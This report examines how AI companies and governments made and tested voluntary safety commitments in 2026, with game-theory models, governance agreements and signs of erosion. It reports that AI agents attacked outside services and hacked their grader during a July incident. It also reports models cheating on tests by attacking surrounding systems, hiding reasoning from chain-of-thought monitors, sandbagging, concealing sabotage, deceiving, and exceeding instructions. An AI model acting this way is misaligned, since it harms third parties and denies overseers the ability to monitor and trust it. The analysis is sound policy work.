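Under the framework, a Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until those safeguards were ready, as its framework required. That requirement accounts for the halt to some Astra work on 7 August. It explains the two-week pause less well, because OpenAI later described that pause as a response to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's models had just attacked five outside services, so it had good reason to stop and secure its systems even without a published framework.

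The framework led OpenAI to restrict work on Astra 25 days before it confirmed that the model was Critical. An April 2025 clause might have let the company relax its requirements for Astra in response to a rival's model, as Fortune (2025) reported that the clause could apply even to a critical-risk model. OpenAI did not cite a rival's model as a reason to do so.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presented the evidence that Astra was Critical. Astra got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because it might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a particular file.

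In the same post, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the condition for releasing it. The company had trained the model to refuse more requests and planned to let only a small group of testers use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first. In tests where users tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden attacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the July incident, giving the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none.

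A skeptic can point to how quickly OpenAI moved. It released Astra 27 days after saying the model might be Critical, and in that time it wrote new security standards, introduced them and decided they were good enough. It restarted its largest training run, for future versions of Astra, four days before confirming that Astra itself was Critical. OpenAI said the new requirements were in place by then, but it was judging its own work, and the framework left it to decide what "sufficiently" meant.

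OpenAI had also said on 18 August that it would revise the framework, but gave no date for the revision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented its new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards. A company that rewrites a rule while applying it may fit the rule to the model it wants to release. There is no sign that OpenAI did this with Astra. Its definition of Critical was the same on 1 September as on 7 August, and it released the model under the existing framework.

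A better reason for doubt came on the day of the release, when OpenAI disclosed in *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes hid acts of sabotage. OpenAI stressed that it had found this mainly when it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer safety rules than Sol overall. Still, OpenAI had spent August strengthening its protections, including monitoring, and monitoring worked less well on Astra, the model that most needed it.

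OpenAI seems to have kept its promise to slow down, which required a real sacrifice. It also promised not to release Astra until the safeguards were sufficient, but the framework let OpenAI judge their sufficiency itself, so whether it kept that promise depends on its own judgment.

Four weeks later OpenAI made a decision that is harder to explain as a formality, confirming that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. In tests, it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but objected that a private company should not decide alone whether a potentially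 dangerous product reaches the public. The same objection applies to Astra, which OpenAI did release.

### Amodei's plan for slowing down

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's example. In August it said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, but in September its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down.

Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI was doing more of the work of building better AI, and progress had sped up drastically since about the start of the summer. He was also alarmed that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

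Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. This is somewhat at odds with Anthropic's confidence a month earlier. By "pacing" he meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm that they had done so, not that anyone should stop training.

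He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because researchers could have learned little about controlling dangerous AI from the models of that time, which could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any significant way. Current models show many of the faults that researchers want to understand. He thought that an extra year or two of studying these faults before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

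His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of competition law.
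3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic's only commitment that did not depend on its rivals was to the evaluators. Evaluators can show whether a company is being careful, but they do not slow it down. Amodei looked to rivals and governments for a limit on speed. Anthropic had divided its safety policy in much the same way in February.

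The evaluators could make the other steps easier, though, and the governments of 1939 had no observers like them. If every company had evaluators who could publish their findings, each company would know much more about the others, and Anthropic might get the evidence about competitors that its February promises depend on.

By November, Amodei (2026) had turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most capable models. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, and hoped to formalize them over time. He still thought stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead. But he wrote that Anthropic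 would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

The November essay also contains Amodei's case for acting first. When people choose Anthropic over another employer because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few have done this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the game described earlier, this recruiting advantage would have to be worth more than 2 points a round to make restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. It may be worth that much when the practice requires little of a company, but it is less likely to make up for months of delay to a leading model. Amodei's evidence is his own experience, and he heads a company that benefits from the argument.

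OpenAI also called for pacing, as Jackson notes. According to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted. The plaintiffs in that lawsuit alleged that leaders at Google and SpaceXAI, the SpaceX division that includes Elon Musk's xAI, had publicly supported a slowdown too. Companies give up little by making such statements until they have to hold back a model.

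### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's, a step it had promised weeks earlier. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
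|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Four organizations, including METR |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organization |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Evaluators publish independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Delay | Not among the announced terms | OpenAI can request one |

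Anthropic's terms give METR broader access, while OpenAI's include more organizations. An agreed scope lets evaluators examine one subject closely, but they may miss problems outside it. Anthropic's other outside evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model. If evaluators had found the safeguards inadequate and agreed to a request to delay publication by a month, the public would have learned of it only after the release. Redactions can also hide details that other experts would need to check a conclusion, though both companies do have legitimate secrets, including weaknesses that an attacker could use.

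METR works inside both companies, so it could notice if one became less careful than the other, but it can tell the public only what its agreements allow. Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, and Amodei made the same comparison in September. However, bank examiners have government authority and can stay when a bank wants them to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by the company's invitation.

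### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a safety agreement that used Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Martinez (2026), in *Donald Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Agreement With Awkward Misspelling*. Amodei signed for Anthropic four days after an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk.

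The accord has four layers of controls and audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that it includes both internal and external reviews. In November Amodei wrote that it also advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, so Google, Meta and SpaceXAI endorsed something close to his proposal, at least in general terms.

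The accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Several layers of review can catch a mistake that one team missed. They are less useful when a company's directors decide to take a risk because a rival is about to release a better model, since most of the layers answer to those directors. An outside auditor could object, but the accord gives the auditor no power to stop them.

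The accord still has one advantage over the companies' separate safety frameworks. Five leading American developers accepted the same text at the same time, so each can cite a shared standard when it criticizes another.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November governments and companies signed another voluntary agreement in Paris, which the French presidency published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Synthesia and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had hacked in July. The United States and China did not sign. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to sign both this agreement and the White House accord.

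The signers promised to work on a common way of evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also promised to share information about serious incidents. Governments offered whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting dangers. If companies shared incident reports as promised, rivals could learn of an accident like the one in July early enough to check their own systems. But the signers agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

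The developers' firmest commitment was to have ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Rules that apply only at release would not have covered the July incident, which happened during internal testing. The commitment doesn't cover copies that other people have downloaded, which matters for companies that publish their models' weights.

The promise requires a company to be able to stop a model, but not to stop it at any particular level of danger. The Paris signers cited the Seoul commitments as groundwork but did not repeat the Seoul promise to hold back models that were too risky. OpenAI had already shown in August that it could halt training, so it probably had to do little more to meet the new commitment.

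Developers hedged their promise on outside evaluation much more heavily. They said they would support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". Anthropic and OpenAI already had arrangements with METR or were about to announce them. A signer that admitted no outside evaluators could read this wording as permission to keep excluding them.

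*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the agreement lacked teeth. The text contains no deadlines and no common limit on risk, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken it. But some of its promises could become stricter without another summit, because the signers agreed to comply with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognize, under those authorities' oversight. Each government can decide how demanding its standards will be.

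## What lets a voluntary commitment survive competition

The governments that answered Roosevelt's appeal in 1939 faced no set penalty for breaking their promises, and they abandoned their restraint within about a year. The companies that signed the White House accord and the Paris Call face no set penalty either. Whether they keep their promises depends partly on how similar their situation is to that of the governments in 1939, and partly on conditions that companies and lawmakers can change.

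### Where the comparison with war breaks down

AI companies compete for customers, staff and investment, but they are not trying to destroy each other. A court can fine them or order them to stop, which no court could do to wartime Britain or Germany. They also share an interest in avoiding accidents, because one company's disaster could bring lawsuits and strict rules for all of them.

Retaliation also works differently for AI companies than for air forces. Britain answered the bombing of London by bombing Berlin. If a company answers a rival's recklessness by dropping its own safeguards, most of the added danger falls on the public rather than the rival. Bad publicity, a lost contract or a fine would hurt the rival more. Companies therefore have less reason than air forces to retaliate in kind, although several of their safety frameworks allow it.

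In other ways, restraint is harder for AI companies. No single raid in 1940 could have decided the war, but some people in AI expect a small lead to grow into a decisive one, because capable models speed up the development of better models. Patell and Guest (*Demonstrating Restraint*, 2026) consider an extreme case in which the United States gains lasting power over every other country. They stress that this may never be possible, but that rivals who fear it might still start a war to prevent it. A company that expects a small lead to become decisive likewise has a reason to cut corners now, even if it is wrong.

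Breaches are also harder to see. Londoners knew at once when bombs fell, but a company trains its models inside its own data centers. Sometimes even the company doesn't notice what its models are doing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, says the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

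### Hidden breaches and a race that may end

The repeated game described earlier assumed that each side sees a breach at once. Suppose instead that a breach stays hidden for *k* rounds. The side that breaks the restraint gets 5 points in each of those rounds, and after the discovery both sides break it for good and get 1. With *d* as the weight a side gives to the next round:

- Keeping forever is still worth 3/(1 − *d*).
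- Breaking is worth [5(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *d*ᵏ]/(1 − *d*).

Keeping is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*ᵏ, which means *d*ᵏ ≥ 0.5.

The contest may also end after each round with probability *q*, for instance because one company has pulled so far ahead that later rounds don't matter. Each side then weights the next round by only *d*(1 − *q*), so restraint requires [*d*(1 − *q*)]ᵏ ≥ 0.5. With *d* = 0.95 and *k* = 4, restraint holds at *q* = 0.10, where the left side is 0.53, but fails at *q* = 0.15, where it is 0.43.

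| Rounds a breach stays hidden | Lowest *d* that sustains restraint if the contest never ends | Highest *q* that allows restraint if *d* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

These figures assume two equal sides, no false alarms, and no prize when the contest ends. A prize makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose the winner gets 100 points, each side has an even chance of winning if both behave alike, and a side that breaks the restraint alone has a 75 percent chance. At *q* = 0.10, breaking alone is then worth an extra 0.10 × (0.75 − 0.50) × 100 = 2.5 points a round, which raises the threshold from 2/4 = 0.5 to (2 + 2.5)/(4 + 2.5) = 0.69. The longest a breach can stay hidden without restraint collapsing falls from four rounds to two (0.855² = 0.73, but 0.855³ = 0.63).

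Nobody knows the real values of *q* or the prize, and rival companies may estimate them very differently. But the calculation shows that faster detection can offset a good deal of impatience, and that a company expecting the race to end soon needs much faster detection to hold back.

### Other models of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) models a race that happens only once, so nobody can punish a breach later. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

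Suppose two teams know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and each team considers losing as bad as a disaster. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster, because at any higher level the other team could win by taking less care. If each team instead values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the leader can choose 0.4. The other team could then win only with a safety level below 0.2, which would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it lets the leader win.

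In this model, more teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. Better knowledge of each other's capabilities can also increase it, because teams that know they are close in capability cut safety further. This complicates the case for transparency. Outsiders who check a company's safeguards can reassure its rivals, but a company that publishes only how capable its models are may encourage its rivals to race.

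*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts, Santos and colleagues, 2022) models a population of developers in which successful strategies spread. Punishing all risk-taking could hold back useful innovation, but letting developers choose whether to sign an agreement, and punishing only signers who broke it, led to good results across the short races studied. This is encouraging for voluntary agreements in general, but less so for the White House accord and the Paris Call, which don't punish signers who break them.

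Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A country that had won decisive power might no longer care about the embarrassment of breaking a public promise. Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't help much either, because an aggressive country would pay the same amount to avoid being attacked before it was ready. They see more potential in costs that depend on later conduct, such as assets held in escrow that the country forfeits if it breaks its word.

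A company could make a similar deposit. In the example above where restraint failed (*d* = 0.95, *k* = 4, *q* = 0.15), breaking the commitment is worth about 1.55 points more than keeping it. The company would lose its deposit only after four rounds, and only if the race was still going, so a point forfeited then is worth about 0.425 now. The deposit would have to be at least 1.55/0.425, or about 3.7 points, which is more than a company gets from a round of joint restraint.

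### Choosing what to measure

An agreement needs a limit that companies can check quickly and cannot easily satisfy while ignoring its purpose. Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, seemed a good candidate because large data centers are hard to hide. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives evidence that compute is a poor guide to capability. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

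This matters because California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses 10²⁶ operations as its threshold. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's Chinese-language article *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, which McCandlish expected to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. But a lower threshold will also go out of date as training methods improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, then two years from now a company can train an equally capable model with a ninth of the compute it needs today.

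The evidence also weakens the case for international plans that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that developers could soon train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor, if they can't already. A reply points out that Anthropic's figure covers most of its models, not all, so the most capable ones may have used more.

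In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure, the loss from pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict text before it learns from rewards. Each company would promise not to go below a common limit on loss, combined with other measurements, until researchers could understand and monitor models well enough. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

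Kaplan praised the idea but saw three problems with loss as a limit. The Chinese-language article 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarizes them:

- Loss ignores what a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, but scored 137 on a general measure of capability while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- Companies could change their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.
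- Companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of the second problem. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be very capable, but it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would easily notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods without using them, then catch up very quickly if the limit ended or they broke it. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable outside party judges compliance, because companies could improve a flawed standard once they had one.

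Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the actual dangers but require more judgment, and Anthropic had already struggled to tell whether its models had crossed the thresholds in its own framework. A limit on compute is clearer because compute is easier to measure than danger. Schelling's argument for simple lines supports such a limit, but "no gas" was a useful line because it banned the weapon itself. A limit on compute or loss restricts a proxy for dangerous capability, and companies can learn to produce the capability without crossing the line.

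### Detecting a breach

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that auditors check how companies divide their computing power. Each company would record every job run on its chips, and auditors would sort the jobs into categories such as capabilities research, safety work and serving customers. In the paper's example, an agreement to slow down cuts capabilities research from 66 percent of a company's computing to 20 percent.

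A limit on capabilities work depends on how that work is defined. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that counting everything a company does as capabilities work would be the hardest rule to evade. They still prefer exceptions, because companies could then use the computing they save for safety work. In doubtful cases they would count a job as capabilities work, since they consider missing a hidden effort to speed up development worse than discouraging some harmless research.

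Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail if companies tried hard to cheat. They estimate that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 percent. Auditors could then easily distinguish a company that had cut its capabilities research to 20 percent from one still at 66 percent, but a company could hide a smaller breach.

More access also has drawbacks. Companies keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's would hurt the company. Auditors who see everything could leak valuable methods or become targets for spies. Embedded evaluators can ease this problem if they are allowed to report a broken limit without publishing the company's secrets.

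### Answering a breach

Under permanent retaliation, one false alarm ends restraint for good, so companies might instead retaliate for a fixed number of rounds and then return to restraint. This more forgiving agreement needs good monitoring, because retaliation has to last longer to deter a breach that stays hidden. With *d* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.10, two rounds of retaliation are enough to make cheating unprofitable if the other side sees the breach at once, but 14 are needed if the breach stays hidden for four rounds.

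Companies could punish a rival for breaking a commitment without making their own models more dangerous. An agreement might start with a private warning and a deadline for fixing the problem, then move to a public report, exclusion from shared security information, and finally a fine. Gradual penalties would have suited what Anthropic found when it reviewed its first year under its safety policy. It had completed some tests late, which hardly justified a rival abandoning its own safeguards.

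A slow series of warnings works poorly against a company that is days from releasing a very dangerous model. Companies can also learn that small breaches bring only light penalties, and decide to accept those penalties and breach anyway. An agreement could skip the early steps when a breach might cause irreversible harm, but the members would have to decide in advance which breaches those are.

### Making restraint affordable

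A restraint is easier to keep when there is less to gain by breaking it. If breaking first yields 4 points instead of 5, the threshold falls from 0.5 to (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 0.33. With *d* = 0.95 and a breach hidden for four rounds, restraint can survive a *q* of up to 0.20 instead of 0.11.

Dean and Larsen's plan uses this principle. In their example of a slowdown, the company uses 51 percent of its computing to serve customers, so it earns money from chips that would otherwise have gone to research. Safeguards that make a product more reliable may even pay for themselves, if customers value them.

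But promises that are easy to keep may achieve little. The 1963 test ban still let the superpowers test weapons underground, and the Paris signers' promise to be able to shut down their models still lets them keep training. The most valuable restraint is probably delaying a model that a rival could soon match, and a company acting alone can't make that delay easy to sustain.

### Rivals outside the agreement

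No Chinese company signed the White House accord or the Paris Call, and some of the strongest companies that didn't sign publish open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. Once people have a model's weights, they can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

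An agreement among the leaders can still be useful while the outsiders are behind. If the leaders are six months ahead and stop, the outsiders catch up in six months, but if the leaders continue at half speed, their lead lasts a year. Software companies could use that time to fix the flaws that the next open model will be able to exploit. The outsiders might slow down too if they depend on what the leaders publish, but they might speed up if they see a chance to win.

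The agreement doesn't have to include everyone from the start, but if it is to outlast the leaders' advantage, its members have to bring in the Chinese developers or persuade their government to restrain them. On 14 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for the US government to help coordinate a slowdown treaty with China (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Such a treaty would need a measure that both countries could verify, and Anthropic's figures suggest that counting the compute in large training runs won't be enough.

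### Antitrust law

Even companies that want to slow down together may not be allowed to. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make these products. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs say the companies formed an illegal agreement largely on 12 September, when the leaders of three rival companies publicly supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement by senior employees of several companies that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

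The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They object to companies agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", which they say reduces the value of their subscriptions.

The evidence of an agreement looks thin. American law allows competitors to behave alike as long as they haven't agreed to do so, and praising a rival's essay is not obviously an agreement. But if the companies did agree, saying that they acted for safety would not necessarily protect them from liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures, but the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem.

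The legal suspicion is well founded, because the same mathematics explains how cartels keep prices high. Each member holds back because the others will retaliate if it doesn't. A promise of the form "we will hold back if you do" can work for the same reason, which makes it legally awkward. Customers can't easily tell whether a group of companies is delaying better products to protect the public or to protect its profits.

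Companies can limit themselves with less legal risk in at least two ways. Each can adopt a limit independently, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal, although a series of matching promises could still lead to a lawsuit. They can also ask the government for rules or an exemption, which the plaintiffs do not object to, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A law that applies to every company also removes the need for them to trust each other.

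### Organizations that want to hold back

Armies upheld the norm against gas weapons partly because they didn't want to use them. Similarly, a company is more likely to keep a commitment if some of its employees have the authority and the incentive to defend it. For example, a safety team that can delay a release will notice a weakened rule sooner than outsiders would, and has a professional interest in objecting.

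But most AI companies exist to build more capable models, and their researchers gain status by doing so. California alleges that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability." OpenAI says it takes misaligned behavior by its models seriously and has strengthened its safeguards since July, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

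A company founded to be careful can still change its mind. Patell and Guest point out that a country's intentions may shift because new people take charge or because great power comes within reach, and both can happen to a company. A company can also come to believe that keeping up with its rivals is the best way to protect the public, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its general promise to pause. An organization that values safety is therefore less dependable than one that has no use for the forbidden method, as was the case for the British army with gas.

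### What the laws can enforce

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that breaks its own voluntary rules may also break the law. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and they can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice.

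| | Main duties | Power to stop a model | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | None specifically provided | $1 million per violation |
| **RAISE Act** | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 72 hours | None specifically provided | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
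| **EU AI Act and code** | Assess and reduce severe risks; companies that sign the code's safety chapter proceed only if risks meet criteria they have set | The European Commission can restrict or recall a model | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The first allegations under SB 53 show how much a framework's wording matters. In February the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected this reading but called its own wording "ambiguous".

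The watchdog made a second set of allegations in September. In May, OpenAI had published the framework that SB 53 requires, in which it said it would place each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control. According to Forlini, OpenAI then released two versions of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing the tiers. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework doesn't assess loss of control. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied with the law.

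The maximum fine for three violations would be $3 million. By comparison, Anthropic risked an agreement worth up to $200 million when it refused to drop its two military limits. In the model above, a penalty restored restraint only if it exceeded a whole round's payoff, and neither state's fines are likely to approach that payoff for a company releasing a leading model. The European fine of 3 percent of a year's turnover is much larger, but it may still be less than a company expects to gain by releasing first, though an order to withdraw the model could cost the company more.

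Enforcement also depends on finding breaches. Late changes to SB 53 narrowed the group of whistleblowers it protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (Xinhua, 2026) describes two other laws from September. One sets criteria for independent organizations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a registry of AI auditors, but not until 2029.

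Older laws may give the companies' promises more force. The title page of California's suit against OpenAI cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict safeguards that it did not maintain. It wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices at issue, which could cost far more than an SB 53 fine. But if companies can be sued over their safety promises, their lawyers will have a reason to make future ones vaguer.

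In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, the governor ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). A company can sincerely want a law whose rules it would not follow voluntarily, because the law also binds its rivals. It may also hope that the rules will burden smaller competitors more.

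For now, SB 53 does little to stop a company from weakening its own framework. If a company makes a significant change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A framework can also satisfy the law while letting the company lower its safeguards when a rival does, because the company is still following its own rules.

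## Signs that a commitment is eroding

Governments and companies often give up a restraint by changing an exception, a definition or the person in charge, and they seldom announce that they are giving it up. An outsider who knows what to look for can sometimes notice these changes before the restraint is gone.

### Eight signs at AI companies

| Sign | How to check | Dated instance |
|---|---|---|
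| Exceptions widen between versions | List every "unless" and "except" in both versions, including the footnotes | October 2024: Anthropic extends its exception from extreme emergencies to careless rivals |
| The baseline moves from an absolute standard to what rivals do | Ask whether the same model could pass or fail depending on what others have released | September 2025: Google DeepMind lets comparisons with competitors' models inform its release decisions |
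| Key terms change meaning while the promise keeps its wording | Compare the definitions as well as the promise | July 2026: Anthropic narrows "highly capable" |
| A threshold changes as it is about to bind | Compare the date of the change with the next release | May 2025: Anthropic narrows a security standard about a week before applying it |
| Deadlines pass unremarked | Keep a calendar of promised dates and look for explanations | August 2025: xAI publishes its full framework six months late |
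| Unverified claims about others justify a breach | Ask for the evidence, and check that it predates the breach | No clear breach; in February 2026 Anthropic cites its rivals when withdrawing a promise |
| Authority to stop moves to people who gain from continuing | Find out who can halt a release and whom they answer to | September 2025: Google DeepMind replaces three named councils with an "appropriate governance function" |
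| Internal objectors leave or lose access | Track departures from safety teams, and whether those who leave may speak | May 2024: Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigns and says products had taken priority |

Being late is not in itself a sign of erosion. Anthropic finished some tests three days late in 2024 but reported the delay itself. xAI's delay is more worrying because its February 2025 draft consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

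The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that it is still unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of the company's executives. Google DeepMind's new wording doesn't prove that anyone gained or lost power. At OpenAI, leaders can override the internal safety advisory group.

### The same signs in the bombing record

The next table shows how long each sign appeared before restraint collapsed. The dates used for collapse are 7 September 1940 for Germany, when the mass raids on London began; 14 February 1942 for Britain, when the Air Ministry made civilian morale the main target; and 9 March 1945 for the United States, when it raided Tokyo.

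| Sign | Dated instance | Months before collapse | Could outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider exceptions | September 1940: British crews no longer have to bring unused bombs home | 17 | No |
| Baseline set by rivals | September 1941: British planners use the damage to Coventry as their yardstick | 5 | No |
| Redefined terms | June 1940: British "military targets" come to include factories | 20 | Partly, from where bombs fell |
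| Threshold changed as it binds | 30 October 1943: American commanders drop a 12-day-old rule that crews must see a German city to bomb it as a secondary target | 16 | No |
| Missed deadlines | None: the pledges of 1939 set no deadlines | – | – |
| Unverified claims | May 1940: Germany blames its enemies for its own bombs on Freiburg | 4 | They heard the claim but could not check it |
| Authority moves | February 1942: the Air Ministry adopts area bombing without a ruling from the cabinet's Defence Committee | 0 | No |
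| Objectors removed | January 1945: Haywood Hansell loses his command after protesting against a fire raid | 2 | They saw only the change of commander |

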